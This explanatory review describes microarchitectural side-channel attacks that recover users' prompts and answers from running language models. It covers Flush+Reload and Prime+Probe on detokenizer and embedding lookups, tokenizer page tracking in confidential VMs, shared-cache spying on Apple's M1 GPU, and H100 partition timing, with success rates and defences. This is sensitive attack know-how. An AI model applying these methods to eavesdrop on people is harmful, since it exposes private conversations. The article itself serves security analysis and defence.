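Hornetz and colleagues also point out that some entries span two cache lines. Token 1000 lies entirely in the line for set 49, token 1001 lies partly in set 49 and partly in set 50, and token 1002 lies entirely in set 50. Under ideal conditions, someone who can see exactly which lines the program reads could tell all three apart.

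An attacker using Prime+Probe on the L1 cache gains less from this, because the mapping from token IDs to cache sets repeats every 512 tokens. Tokens 1000, 1512 and 2024 have the same position in their pages, so they use the same cache sets. Even a perfect reading would leave about 250 candidates in a vocabulary of 128,000.

The formula doesn't fit every program. Hugging Face's tokenizer library keeps its decode table in a hash map, which arranges the entries differently each time the program starts. But the attacker can learn which cache sets a token uses by observation instead of calculating them, as long as the token uses the same memory every time until the program restarts.

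### Timing the measurement

A decode lookup reads only a few cache lines, so an attacker who measured the L1 cache at random moments would mostly record other activity. Weiss and colleagues solved this by combining the two cache attacks.

The victim's decode table is private, but the code that reads it is usually in a shared library. The attacker uses Flush+Reload on the library's decode function to learn when the victim is about to look up a token, then uses Prime+Probe to measure all 64 cache sets. On the desktop running llama.cpp, the best measurement lasted 15 microseconds. If the model produces a token every 10 milliseconds, the attacker ignores more than 99.8 per cent of the activity on the core.

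To test the trigger, the researchers simulated 1.2 million decodes at random intervals of 10 to 30 milliseconds. The attacker detected 97.66 per cent of them and recorded no false alarms. At that rate, the attacker would miss about five tokens in a 200-token answer, and slightly less than half of all 32-token passages would be complete.

The researchers also tried the last-level cache, but the attacker couldn't measure enough of its sets during the short lookup.

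The method depends on the victim decoding each token as it arrives, as chat programs usually do. If a program decoded the complete answer all at once, the lookups would be too close together for the attacker to measure separately.

### From cache readings to text

Weiss and colleagues first trained a classifier to identify the token from a single reading, but it was right less than 1 per cent of the time. This is unsurprising, because 500 Phi-3-mini tokens share each cache set, so someone who knew the correct set and guessed among them would be right 0.2 per cent of the time.

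They then divided the tokens into 64 groups with similar readings and gave each group a symbol. They had tried between 1 and 128 groups, and 48 and 64 worked about equally well, so the match with the 64 cache sets is partly a coincidence. About 75 per cent of new readings landed in the right group, which means an answer becomes a string of symbols of which roughly a quarter are wrong.

Such a string can still be readable because language is predictable. Suppose the recovered text so far is "The capital of Peru is" and the next symbol stands for a group of 2,000 tokens. Few of those tokens could plausibly come next. If the group contains "Lima" but not "the", "a" or "located", the next word is almost certainly "Lima".

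The researchers fine-tuned Flan-T5-XL, an open language model from Google, to translate symbols into text in 32-token segments. One copy of the model translates the first segment. Another translates each later segment and also receives the text recovered from the segment before it, so an early mistake about the topic can spread through the rest of the answer.

A language model trained on chatbot answers could also produce plausible text without any information from the cache. The test with a single group checks for this by giving every token the same symbol, so that the symbols show only the number of tokens. The success rate fell almost to zero, so the text recovered from general chatbot answers must have depended on the cache readings.

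### How much of each answer the attack recovered

The main tests used two models, two tokenizer libraries and two Intel computers (a laptop with an i7-8650U processor and a desktop with an i7-11700K). The table gives the results for UltraChat, a collection of general chatbot conversations. The attack success rate is the share of recovered texts that another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, accepted as matching the original. "Close in meaning" is the share of full answers with a cosine similarity of at least 90 per cent.

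| Library | Computer | Model | First segment: success | First segment: exact | Full answer: success | Full answer: close in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp | Laptop | Phi-3-mini | 57.5% | 16.3% | 85.2% | 55.4% |
| llama.cpp | Laptop | Llama 3 | 39.7% | 4.8% | 72.0% | 34.7% |
| llama.cpp | Desktop | Phi-3-mini | 61.6% | 18.4% | 87.4% | 58.5% |
| llama.cpp | Desktop | Llama 3 | 44.5% | 7.8% | 74.8% | 41.7% |
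| Hugging Face | Laptop | Phi-3-mini | 58.8% | 13.1% | 86.1% | 54.1% |
| Hugging Face | Laptop | Llama 3 | 25.5% | 2.6% | 56.7% | 21.1% |
| Hugging Face | Desktop | Phi-3-mini | 55.2% | 14.1% | 84.0% | 51.8% |
| Hugging Face | Desktop | Llama 3 | 43.0% | 6.3% | 73.3% | 39.3% |

Llama 3 was harder to attack than Phi-3-mini in every pairing. Weiss and colleagues attribute this to its vocabulary, which is four times as large and so puts four times as many tokens in each cache set. The attack also worked less well on a newer laptop processor, the 13th-generation i9-13950HX. With llama.cpp, it succeeded on 38.4 per cent of first segments from Phi-3-mini and 32.0 per cent of those from Llama 3. The researchers suggest that the newer chip's prefetchers add noise.

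Success rates were often higher on two more specialised collections. For ChatDoctor, which contains answers to medical questions, the rate for full answers ranged from 59.8 to 92.9 per cent. (The paper's text gives the range as about 78 to 93 per cent, which omits the lowest result in its table.) For Code-Alpaca, a collection of short programs, the rate ranged from 49.4 to 95.9 per cent.

Repetitive answers probably account for some of the success on ChatDoctor. One answer in the paper begins by welcoming the patient to Chat Doctor and saying that the writer has read the query and understands the patient's concerns. This stock opening fills more than half of a 32-token segment, and a model trained on such answers could reproduce it with little information from the cache. The single-group test would measure how much these openings contribute, but the researchers ran it only on UltraChat.

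### What the judge accepted

The success rates depend on a lenient judge. The paper's main text describes a success as a text with equivalent meaning, but GPT-4.1-mini's instructions for UltraChat were to accept a text that captured the same "topic, intent, structure, style, or key points even if partial or noisy".

One original answer in the paper begins by comparing fibromyalgia with chronic fatigue syndrome. The attack turned this into a sentence about cyanobacteria and fungi but kept the phrase "share some common symptoms". The judge counted it as a success. An attacker who read it would learn that the answer compared two things but would be badly wrong about what they were.

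The judging was similarly lenient for code. The main text says that a successful reconstruction had to do the same job as the original, but the judge's instructions required only the same general topic, structure or tools. In one accepted example, the original program encrypts text and the recovered one tries to compute a hash.

This leniency helps explain why success rates are higher for full answers than for first segments. A longer text gives the judge more chances to find something in common with the original. In one ChatDoctor test, the success rate rose from 84.7 per cent for first segments to 90.1 per cent for full answers, while the average cosine similarity fell from 84.4 to 75.3 per cent. No more than 0.5 per cent of full UltraChat answers were exact matches.

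These success rates also can't be compared directly with those for the embedding attack, because success is defined differently there. The decode attack relies much more on a language model's guesses, since each reading leaves hundreds or thousands of candidates and the language model has to choose almost every word. In the embedding attack, the language model only has to fill the gaps, because each embedding row identifies its token.

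Secrets that are hard to predict should therefore be much safer from the detokenizer attack. In one recovered program, the attack correctly reproduced the call that connects to a database but replaced the username "user" and the password "pass" with "root" and 0. The judge accepted this version too. The attack may reveal that someone is writing a database program or asking about oral thrush, but the language model has no basis for guessing the random digits of an API key.

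### From assembled recordings to a live program

For most of the tests, the researchers ran the decode function repeatedly and collected 50 readings for each token, 30 for training and 20 for testing. They then matched these readings to existing texts, rather than recording complete answers as a model produced them. This let them test many thousands of answers, but the victim was doing less than a real chatbot would. Since they had a reading for every token, the assembled answers presumably also had no gaps from missed triggers.

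The exception was a test on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that manages files and personal tasks on a user's computer. The agent ran Phi-3-mini through llama.cpp, and the researchers recorded cache activity while it answered prompts from UltraChat. The attack succeeded on 30.1 per cent of first segments, compared with 61.6 per cent in the corresponding assembled test. Average cosine similarity was 42.2 per cent, compared with 71.6 per cent in the assembled test.

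Weiss and colleagues attribute the drop to varying timing and imperfect alignment between the readings and the text. A smaller training set may also have contributed. The live test used 25,000 prompts, while the main UltraChat tests had about 287,000 answers for training alone.

The live result is the best guide to how a real attack would perform, though it comes from one model and ordinary chat prompts. It doesn't show what an attacker would learn from an agent reading someone's email or handling passwords. No independent test of the attack seems to have appeared by early October 2026.

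### Profiling the running program

Before the attack, the attacker has to learn which cache readings belong to which tokens. Programs that run models locally often make this easy. Ollama, for example, accepts prompts from any program on the same computer, so the attacker can send its own prompts and record the cache readings as the answers come back.

In an assembled test with Phi-3-mini on the laptop, 250 prompts asking the model to repeat chosen tokens were enough for a success rate above 55 per cent. At ten tokens per prompt, they covered only about 2,500 of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary, but these were the most common ones. The researchers put the time at about six minutes.

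Such prompts look odd, so the researchers also calculated that about 7,650 ordinary questions would provide the same readings, and estimated that this would take three hours. That estimate may be too low. The six-minute figure implies a speed of about 35 tokens a second, which would allow only about 50 tokens per answer over three hours, and many UltraChat answers are much longer.

The attacker's profile applies only to the running copy of the program, because a restart moves the decode table in memory. The attacker also has to train the translation models, which took the researchers up to six hours for first segments and up to four days for the rest, on a powerful GPU. The victim's program doesn't have to keep running during the training, since an attacker could save readings of private answers and translate them later, as long as the readings come from the same run as the profile.

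The attacker must also stay on the sibling SMT thread of the core that runs the detokenizer. Weiss and colleagues note that an ordinary program can find out which core the victim is using and ask the operating system to run it on that core's sibling thread. Recent Intel desktop and laptop chips combine fast cores, which have SMT, with slower cores that don't. When the detokenizer runs on a slower core, the attacker has no sibling thread and misses the tokens decoded there.

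### The evidence about GPUs and servers

The desktop computer had two Nvidia graphics cards, but the paper doesn't state whether the OpenClaw test used either. The other tests recorded repeated runs of the decode function, so they provide little evidence of how a GPU affects the signal. As with the attacks on layer functions, the claim that this attack works on GPU users is based on how the software is built.

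The reasoning is stronger here, though, because the decode function in ordinary tokenizer libraries has only a CPU version, unlike some of TensorFlow's functions, and every token has to pass through it before a user can read it. Moving layers to the GPU may even make the readings less noisy by keeping the model's arithmetic out of the CPU's L1 cache, but no published measurement confirms this.

Weiss and colleagues tested only llama.cpp and Hugging Face's library, not vLLM or any other program built to serve many users. But vLLM does the same kind of lookup. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran it with an Nvidia H100 GPU, and their paper, *OTRO*, describes both the tokenizer and the detokenizer as running on the CPU. It also proposes a way to hide the lookups in both.

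A server would still be a harder target than a personal computer, because it may produce tokens for dozens of users in each step and decode them in quick succession. The attacker would have to separate the decoding lookups and work out which ones belonged to the same conversation. A server with a single active user would be closer to the conditions in the tests.

### How splitting the question into tokens leaks it

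The detokenizer handles only the answer, but the question goes through the tokenizer, which also reads tables on the CPU at addresses that depend on the text.

Lee and colleagues illustrate this with the word "BPE", preceded by a space. The tokenizer looks up the four characters, then checks which neighbouring pairs it can merge: the space with B, B with P, and P with E. In the next round it checks a pair that begins with "space-B", which shows that it merged the first two characters. Someone who knows the tables and sees every address can follow the merges and work out the tokens.

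The tokenizer's lookups also reveal the order of the words, because a tokenizer works through the text by fixed rules. llama.cpp tries many fragments while it looks for merges, then looks up the final pieces from left to right. In the embedding attack by Gao and colleagues, by contrast, the attacker gets the question's tokens out of order.

Hornetz and colleagues demonstrated an attack on these lookups against a confidential virtual machine, which encrypts its memory so that the cloud company running the computer can't read it. The attacker was the cloud company or someone who had taken over its software. Such an attacker still controls when the virtual machine can use each page of memory.

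The attacker blocks the pages that contain the tokenizer's table. When the tokenizer tries to read one, the processor stops the virtual machine and reports to the attacker which page it was. The attacker allows the read, checks which cache lines it loaded, and blocks the page again. Because the virtual machine stops at each new page, the attacker can record the lookups in order without having to match the tokenizer's speed.

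As with the detokenizer, the attacker first has to send prompts to locate each token's entry. For Llama 3.2 this took about six hours, and the results remained valid until the program restarted. The researchers then recorded each test prompt once, using 500 one-sentence questions and 500 invented customer profiles.

| Result | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average character similarity, questions | 91.5% | 94.2% |
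| Questions recovered perfectly | 287 of 500 | 316 of 500 |
| Social Security number recovered | 90.8% | 99.8% |
| Card number, expiry date and security code all recovered | 79.2% | 93.6% |

The researchers used a language model to pick out the prompt from the fragments the tokenizer had tried when the prompts were questions. They didn't use one for the customer profiles, so the digits came directly from the recorded lookups. This attack can therefore recover random numbers that the detokenizer attack would probably miss.

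The victim in these tests ran the model on a CPU. Hornetz and colleagues argue that using a GPU would make no difference, because tokenization normally stays on the CPU. The argument is convincing for the same reason as with the detokenizer, and Lee and colleagues' H100 system does tokenize on the CPU.

Moving the tokenizer to the GPU would take these lookups out of the CPU's caches. When Lee and colleagues tried this, tokenization became 631.7 times slower, because each merge depends on the previous one, while GPUs are good at doing many independent operations at once. A slowdown that large is probably specific to their implementation, since GraphTok moves the same work to a GPU to save time on long prompts.

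### Could an ordinary program read the question this way?

The tokenizer would be much harder for an unprivileged program to attack than for a cloud company. The program can't block the victim's pages, and it can't use Flush+Reload on the tables because they are in private memory. That leaves Prime+Probe, which is too slow to separate the lookups.

Hornetz and colleagues' speed tests imply that an ordinary table lookup takes well under a tenth of a microsecond. The L1 measurement that Weiss and colleagues used takes 15 microseconds, long enough for a fast tokenizer to make more than a hundred lookups. The attacker would see them all at once, spread across most of the 64 sets and hard to tell apart. The detokenizer is easier to observe only because the model takes several milliseconds to produce each token.

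An attacker might still learn roughly how long the question is from the time the tokenizer spends on it. If the same prompt recurs, the attacker could learn more by measuring at a slightly different moment each time. Neither Hornetz and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues test an unprivileged attacker, so it is unknown how much such a program could learn. When the GPU also handles the embedding lookup, the answer is the better source even for an attacker who wants the question, because answers often repeat part of the question.

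## Can an attacker on the CPU learn the weights or watch the GPU's own memory?

An attacker who times the CPU's caches can almost never learn a model's weights, even when the model runs on the CPU, because multiplying by a weight leaves the same trace whatever its value. The exceptions are programs in which the weights' values determine which code runs or which addresses are read. The attacker also can't watch a discrete GPU's memory, because the GPU's reads don't pass through the CPU's caches. An attacker can sometimes watch the GPU's memory use on chips where the CPU and GPU share a cache, such as Apple's M1.

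### Why multiplication hides the weights

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the results:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The program reads w₁ and x₁, multiplies them, adds the product to a running total and moves on to w₂ and x₂. It reads the same addresses in the same order whether w₁ is 0.5 or −2. The trace depends on *n*, the number of inputs, so cache attacks on matrix multiplication recover layer sizes but not weights.

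Hong and colleagues varied both the weights and the inputs when they tested which lines of TensorFlow's code ran. Neither changed which lines of the multiplication code ran, so DeepRecon couldn't recover the weights either. They hypothesized that no cache attack that monitors a network's instructions can recover the weights, and that obtaining them would amount to being able to read any part of the victim's memory. They didn't try to prove this.

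A record of which lines of code ran can't rule out data leakage, because an embedding lookup runs the same code for every token but reads a different row of the table. The test therefore supports the hypothesis only for attacks on code. Dense multiplication also resists attacks on data, because it reads every weight in a fixed order.

### Where the values change what the program does

Developers often shrink a network by setting its least useful weights to zero, and a program can save time by skipping them. If a neuron's weights are 0.5, 0, 0 and −2, the program reads only the first and fourth inputs. An attacker who saw those reads would learn where the zeros are but not the values of the nonzero weights, because weights of 7 and 0.01 would produce the same reads. A 64-byte cache line also holds 32 two-byte numbers, so the attacker would notice a gap only where the program skipped a whole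 line.

An attacker can also estimate what share of the weights are zero without using the caches, by timing AMX, a matrix multiplication unit built into some Intel server processors. AMX's speed depends partly on the values it handles.

Values also affect addresses in expert routing. MoEcho used a model's choice of experts to infer the user's text, but that choice also depends on the router's weights. An attacker who sent prompts to a secret model might learn, for example, that expert 3 scored higher than expert 5 for some token.

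Many such comparisons would narrow down the router's weights if the attacker knew the vector the router was scoring, but earlier layers calculate that vector using weights that are also secret. The router is also a tiny part of the model. With 4,096 numbers per vector and eight experts, it has 32,768 weights in each layer, while the whole model may have billions.

The clearest exceptions are activation functions, such as ReLU, which transform each neuron's sum before the next layer receives it. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) reports that popular machine-learning frameworks widely use activation functions whose memory reads depend on their input, sometimes because of the underlying math library. The paper uses these reads to recover weights from SGX enclaves, areas of memory that Intel processors protect even from the operating system.

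A single neuron is enough to illustrate the principle. Suppose it calculates *wx* + *b*, where the attacker chooses *x*. Its activation function follows one path for results below 0, another for results from 0 up to 1, and a third for anything higher. The attacker gradually raises *x* and sees the path change at *x* = 1.5 and again at *x* = 2. This gives two equations:

1.5*w* + *b* = 0

2*w* + *b* = 1

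Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 0.5*w* = 1, so *w* = 2 and *b* = −3. If the function had only the threshold at 0, the attacker would learn only the ratio of *b* to *w*. Deeper layers are harder to attack because the attacker can't set their inputs directly.

The attack uses a controlled channel, meaning the attacker runs the operating system and can track the enclave's memory use page by page. The cloud company in the attack by Hornetz and colleagues had similar powers. An unprivileged program lacks them and would have to pick out one neuron's brief calculation among thousands. The activation functions also stop leaking through the CPU's caches when a discrete GPU runs them.

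### Getting the weights without reading them

If a developer retrained only the last few layers of a published network, an attacker who identifies the network may be able to download most of its weights, because the other layers are unchanged. Hong and colleagues point out that an attacker who also knows which layers are unchanged and has some of the training data could train the last layers independently. They claim that the attacker could then "fully estimate" the entire network's parameters.

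That claim is too strong for the retrained layers, because training twice on slightly different data rarely produces the same weights. The attacker would get a substitute that behaves much like the original. The paper describes this approach but doesn't test it. The approach could still work against a network running on a GPU if the attacker can read the order of the host code's calls, because the copied weights come from the internet, not the victim's computer.

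The embedding attacks don't help an attacker steal weights, because anyone who can open the model file to share its pages can also copy it. If the file's permissions keep the attacker out, they prevent both copying and Flush+Reload, which requires those shared pages.

Deduplication doesn't get around this, because it works only on pages the attacker already has a copy of. At most, the attacker could confirm that the victim is running a particular published model.

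The embedding attacks therefore threaten the privacy of a model's users, not the secrecy of a company's weights. The detokenizer attack needs no access to the model file, so it could work against someone using a secret model, but it also recovers only text.

### Separate memory and separate caches

A discrete GPU has its own memory system. On Nvidia's H100, which Gu, Levine and colleagues (2026) studied in *Behind Bars*, each group of cores has a private L1 cache, and all the groups share a 50-megabyte L2 cache. The caches hold copies of data from the card's 80 gigabytes of memory. Data moves between this memory and the computer's main memory over the PCIe bus.

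CPU cores keep their caches coherent, so a core doesn't go on using an old copy of a value after another core has changed it. Flush+Reload works between cores partly because of this coordination, since a line that the attacker flushes disappears from every core's cache. A discrete GPU's caches are outside this coherence system.

When the GPU reads a weight from its own memory, it neither loads a line into the CPU's caches nor pushes one out. Flush+Reload relies on detecting lines that have been loaded and Prime+Probe on detecting lines that have been pushed out, so neither attack can detect the read. This follows from the design of the hardware, but none of the papers discussed here tested it directly.

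For each token, usually only a token number or a list of scores for the possible next tokens still has to cross the bus. If the model doesn't fit on the card, weights may cross too. In a dense model they cross in a fixed order, which reveals no more about their values than dense multiplication does.

An attacker may be able to detect that the PCIe bus is busy without using the caches. Gu and colleagues describe earlier attacks that measured delays on the bus, either while the victim trained a network or while it repeatedly swapped weights between main memory and the GPU. They say such attacks become difficult when the entire model fits in GPU memory, because little data then crosses the bus.

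### A cache that the CPU and GPU share

Apple's M1 chip has no separate graphics memory, so its CPU and GPU share main memory. Reads by either one can leave data in a system-level cache between the processors and that memory. The cache holds 8 megabytes, arranged in 4,096 sets of 16 lines, with 128 bytes per line. *SLAC* describes an attack in which an ordinary program on the CPU uses this cache to observe the GPU's reads.

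The attack depends on the chip caching CPU and GPU reads differently. Data that the CPU reads goes into the CPU's own caches, and moves to the system-level cache only when newer data pushes it out. Data that the GPU reads from memory goes straight into the system-level cache, where it displaces other data. If the CPU's L2 cache already holds the data, the GPU reads it directly from there instead.

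The attacker uses a form of Prime+Probe. It fills the system-level cache by reading more data than the CPU's own caches can hold, so that the excess spills into the system-level cache. After the GPU has run, the attacker times its reads of the spilled data to count how many of the 16 lines in each set have been evicted. Filling the cache takes about 7 milliseconds and checking it about 5. An attacker who can also run code on the GPU can fill the cache in 0.7 milliseconds and gets a cleaner signal, but still has to do the timing on the CPU.

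Other activity, such as drawing the screen, typically displaces one to four lines in each set. The researchers measured this background with a version of the victim's GPU kernel that did no lookups, then subtracted it from the real measurement.

An earlier paper, *EXAM* (Xu, Ding and Fei, 2025), measured only how full Apple's system-level cache was, without distinguishing individual sets. It still reports that an attacker could extract any information shown on the screen by observing the GPU's drawing activity. If that holds in everyday use, an attacker could read both a user's question and the model's answer, wherever the model was running. According to *SLAC*, attacks that distinguished individual sets on Intel chips with a built-in GPU had worked only in the other direction, with a program on the GPU observing the CPU.

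### Reading a GPU's embedding lookups on the M1

*SLAC* ran two small language models, TinyLlama and GPT-2 Medium, on the M1's GPU using PyTorch. The embedding lookup also ran on the GPU. On a discrete card, this defeats the CPU attacks on the embedding table, but on the M1 the lookups left traces in the shared cache.

A row of TinyLlama's embedding table fills 32 cache lines, which fall into 32 neighbouring sets. The attacker can therefore treat the cache as 128 groups of sets and look for the group that the GPU used. About 250 of TinyLlama's 32,000 tokens share each group, but the attacker considers only the 3,000 most common tokens, which leaves about 23 per group.

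The attack identified the right group for each token of the answer at least 98.8 per cent of the time. The attacker then ran its own copy of the victim's model to choose the most likely candidate, given the text recovered so far. For questions, the attacker looked for one keyword from a prepared list of 1,000 diseases or 100 stock-market symbols. The table shows how often it found the right keyword and what share of the answer's tokens it recovered.

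| Model and topic | Keyword, CPU only | Keyword, with GPU access | Answer, CPU only | Answer, with GPU access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, medicine | 76.3% | 91.5% | 70.5% | 75.7% |
| TinyLlama, finance | 80.5% | 94.2% | 73.4% | 78.7% |
| GPT-2 Medium, medicine | 78.2% | 93.4% | 79.2% | 83.6% |
| GPT-2 Medium, finance | 81.2% | 94.8% | 85.3% | 88.9% |

The figures for the answers don't show how much the cache readings contributed. A copy of the victim's model is especially good at predicting what the victim will write, and the paper doesn't test how well the copy guesses without cache readings. Weiss and colleagues ran such a test for the detokenizer attack. The attack also can't recover tokens outside the list of 3,000, and in a medical conversation these may include the names of rare drugs.

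The keyword search would work badly on long questions. The attacker looks for keywords whose groups all appear in the trace, but the question's other words add groups to the trace too. If tokens are spread evenly over TinyLlama's 128 groups, a 20-token question touches about 15 per cent of them, and an unrelated three-token keyword matches by chance about 0.3 per cent of the time. A 200-token question touches about 79 per cent of the groups, and the same keyword matches about half the time.

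Timing could be a more serious obstacle. The attacker needs 5 milliseconds to check the cache, but the GPU starts reading the weights of the model's layers immediately after the embedding lookup, and these reads would soon overwrite the trace of the lookup. TinyLlama's 1.1 billion weights take up 2.2 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than 250 times the size of the system-level cache.

The paper describes filling and checking the cache around each run of the lookup, but doesn't explain how a background program could make the GPU wait in between. It also doesn't explain how an attacker without GPU access would run the empty lookup used to measure the background. The results may therefore come from lookups the researchers ran one at a time, which would be much easier to observe than a normal conversation.

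The paper also describes an attack on graph neural networks, which combine data about connected items to make predictions, such as using data about a person's contacts in a social network to predict something about that person. The GPU reads a separate record for each contact, so an attacker can query the model about one person and identify their contacts from the records the GPU reads. Across five public datasets, the CPU-only attack found between 90.5 and 97.9 per cent of the links, and between 86.6 and 99.8 per cent of the links it reported were real.

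Without GPU access, this version needs about 4,000 repeated measurements to identify individual cache sets. At 12 milliseconds each, the measurements would take 48 seconds per person. Covering the 19,717 nodes of one of the datasets would take about 11 days if each node needed that many.

The researchers tested only the M1. They expect the attack to work on the M1 Pro, M1 Max and M2 after some adjustment, because those chips have the same general design. They are less sure about the M3, which manages GPU memory differently.

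### An attacker on the same GPU

An attacker who can run code on the victim's GPU doesn't need the CPU's caches. Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature is meant to separate customers who share a large GPU. It divides the card into as many as seven partitions, each with its own cores, memory and section of the L2 cache. Gu and colleagues confirmed that reads and writes in one partition don't push data out of another partition's section of the cache, which rules out ordinary Prime+Probe.

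They found a different leak in how the GPU starts work. When host code launches a GPU kernel, the GPU issues memory barriers, which ensure that earlier reads and writes finish before later ones begin. On the H100, these barriers affect every partition. An attacker in another partition can time a particular type of read, which takes about 0.7 per cent longer (about 11 clock cycles in 1,570) while the victim is launching kernels continuously. The difference is small but steady enough to detect.

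The attacker sees how often the victim launches GPU kernels, but no addresses or text. One run of GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small language model, involved about 19,000 launches. The researchers took a measurement every 0.2 milliseconds, so each measurement covered more than one launch on average. They trained classifiers on the recordings or compared how long each stage of the run lasted.

| What the attacker inferred | Test | Result |
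|---|---|---|
| Which model was running | 20 language models | F1 score of 94.3% |
| Length of the answer | GPT-Neo 1.3B, 30 to 100 tokens | Exact length 97.4% of the time |
| Length of the question | GPT-Neo 1.3B | Within steps of about 15 tokens, over 90% of the time |
| Which known prompt was in use | 20 prompts of equal length, one mixture-of-experts model | F1 score of 99% |

An F1 score combines the share of identifications that were correct with the share of cases that the classifier found. Answer length is easy to measure because every extra token requires another pass through the model. The GPU processes the whole question in one pass, so a few extra words make little difference. With Llama 3.2 1B, this stage is so short that the researchers found it very difficult to infer the question's length.

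The classifier used for known prompts had trained on recordings of all 20. Its result shows that the choice of experts affects the pattern of launches, but an attacker couldn't use it to read a prompt that nobody had recorded.

The length measurements also assume that the model handles one request at a time. If it handled several at once, the attacker might see several answers end but couldn't tell which length belonged to which question. The attack on language models worked on the H100 and H200, but not on the older A100 and A30, where launching a GPU kernel doesn't trigger the barriers. Nvidia told the researchers that its newer Blackwell GPUs isolate partitions more strongly and weaken the signal.

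An attacker on the CPU who watched the GPU driver's launch function with Flush+Reload would learn only the times of the launches. Gu and colleagues' experiments show that the timing of launches can be enough to recognise a well-known model and count the tokens in its answer, but nobody appears to have tried this from the CPU. CUDA Graphs would change the timing, though an attacker could probably still count tokens if each one needed its own graph replay.

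## Who could mount these attacks, and what stops them?

An ordinary program on the victim's own computer is best placed to mount these attacks, because it can share a core, library code and often the model file with the victim. A tenant in another cloud virtual machine normally shares at most the last-level cache with the victim, and no published attack on a GPU user's text works with that alone. Most defences remove something the attacker must share with the victim. Several add little overhead, but a defence against one attack usually doesn't stop the others.

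### What the attacker has to share

Three attacks can still matter when a discrete GPU runs the model.

| Attack | Same core through SMT | Library code | Model file | Permission to send prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of layers, from framework functions | No | Yes | No | No |
| Text, from the embedding lookup | No | No | Yes | No |
| Text, from the detokenizer | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

All three use Flush+Reload, so the attacker must also be able to detect whether the victim has cached a line. A shared last-level cache makes this possible. Gao and colleagues note that such attacks can even work between two processors in one machine, because the hardware keeps their caches coherent.

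The next table shows what attacker and victim share in four settings.

| Setting | Core | Last-level cache | Library code | Model file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious application on a personal computer | Yes | Yes | Usually | Usually |
| Another account on a shared workstation | Yes, by default | Yes | If installed for all users | If other users can read it |
| Containers on one host | Unless each has its own cores | Usually | If they use the same image | If both mount the same folder |
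| Cloud virtual machines | Depends on the provider | Often | Only through deduplication | Only through deduplication |

An attacker can build on existing work. Gao and colleagues published the full source code of their attack and their recorded traces. Weiss and colleagues published their reconstruction and evaluation code but withheld anything that could directly enable misuse against real systems.

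### A malicious application on a personal computer

Gao and colleagues describe an attacker who hides spying code in a useful application and distributes it through an ordinary channel such as the Microsoft Store. They argue that this would be safe for the attacker because the code performs only legitimate operations and doesn't tamper with the victim's software.

All three attacks are possible here. SMT is common, and Weiss and colleagues list 638 Intel processors with it from the generations released between 2015 and 2024. Their attacker doesn't need to know which tokenizer library the victim uses. It sends prompts while watching the decode function in each likely library, and the function that becomes active identifies the library.

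Such an application may not need a cache attack, though. On most desktop systems, a program can read the files of the user who started it, which may include saved conversations. A cache attack is more useful when the chat program saves nothing or when the operating system confines the application to its own files. But that confinement may also keep the application from opening the model file, which would stop the embedding attack.

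These attacks are much harder to mount from a web page. Adiletta and Sunar suggest that a browser tab might spy on a local model, and the attacker in Hong and colleagues' antivirus example uses a browser add-on. Code in a browser normally can't run the processor's flush instruction, map a file from the disk or choose its own core, so the victim would probably have to install a separate program along with the add-on.

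### Another account on a shared workstation

A cache attack is more useful on a shared workstation, because the operating system keeps users from reading each other's files. Adiletta and Sunar give the example of an employee who eavesdrops on colleagues' queries to a model on a company server. The employee would need an account that can run programs on that server. Someone who can only query the model over the network can't time the server's caches.

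The accounts share library code if an administrator installed one copy for everyone, because every account then maps the same file. If a user installed a copy in a private folder, other accounts can't map it as long as they can't read the folder. The same goes for the model. Large models take up a lot of disk space, so a laboratory may well keep one copy in a folder that everyone can read, which gives every account the access that the embedding attack needs.

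The detokenizer attacker has to send prompts to the victim's running program. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the same computer, which keeps out strangers on the network but not a colleague with an account on that computer.

### Containers on one host

Containers separate programs' files and network connections, but containers on the same machine share its operating system and CPU. The embedding attack succeeded against a victim in a Docker container. It requires the attacker and victim to have access to the same copy of the model file, as they would if an operator mounted one model folder in several containers. Separate copies occupy separate physical memory, even if their contents are identical.

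Containers that start from the same image usually read its libraries from a single set of files on the host. Two tenants who choose the same popular image may therefore share the tokenizer's code without knowing it.

An operator can stop the detokenizer attack by reserving cores for each container, as long as both hardware threads of a core go to the same container. If the operator assigns single threads instead, two containers may still share a core. The attacker also needs a network connection to the victim's model server, which containers don't have unless the operator provides it.

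### Cloud virtual machines

Each virtual machine has its own operating system, libraries and copy of the model. Two machines share physical pages only through deduplication. Adiletta and Sunar describe the Linux version, Kernel Same-page Merging, which lets a host fit more virtual machines into its memory by merging identical pages. If one machine tries to change a merged page, it receives a private copy. Adiletta and Sunar discuss the danger for clouds in general terms, but they didn't test an attack between virtual machines.

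Cloud companies have long known about these risks. VMware, which makes virtual machine software, turned off page sharing between virtual machines by default in 2014. Amazon said in a 2022 description of its servers that customers' virtual machines don't run on the same core at the same time, except for its low-cost "burstable" types. Policies differ between companies and can change, so customers who depend on these protections have to check with their provider.

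All three attacks rely on Flush+Reload, so they fail without shared pages. Prime+Probe on the last-level cache may still be possible, but it can't measure layer sizes when a GPU does the arithmetic, and Weiss and colleagues found it too slow to monitor the detokenizer. An attacker might try it on the framework functions that start each layer, but none of these papers tested that.

Cloud companies generally sell their largest GPU instances as whole servers, which keeps other customers off the CPU. A smaller instance with one GPU may still share a processor with other customers' instances. If a company rents a whole server and runs containers for several clients on it, those clients could still mount an attack from their containers.

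### Private copies of the model and the library

The simplest defence against the embedding attack is to load the model into private memory instead of mapping its file, which llama.cpp offers as a setting. The attacker can still map the file, but the victim no longer reads those pages during a conversation. Gao and colleagues found that this made loading 17 per cent slower, a delay that occurs only once, at the start. With two or more copies of the program running, memory use rose by nearly 32 per cent because the copies could no longer share the weights.

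Gao and colleagues warn that deduplication could create shared pages again. On Linux, this is less likely for an ordinary chat program than for a virtual machine, because Kernel Same-page Merging normally considers only memory that a program has offered for merging. Software for running virtual machines often offers its memory, but a chat program usually doesn't.

Adiletta and Sunar give mixed advice on turning deduplication off. They say it would significantly improve security in public clouds, then that it is generally not recommended because it reduces performance, and finally that such measures are probably necessary. The main drawback is higher memory use, which matters on a host packed with small, similar virtual machines but much less on one that runs a single large model.

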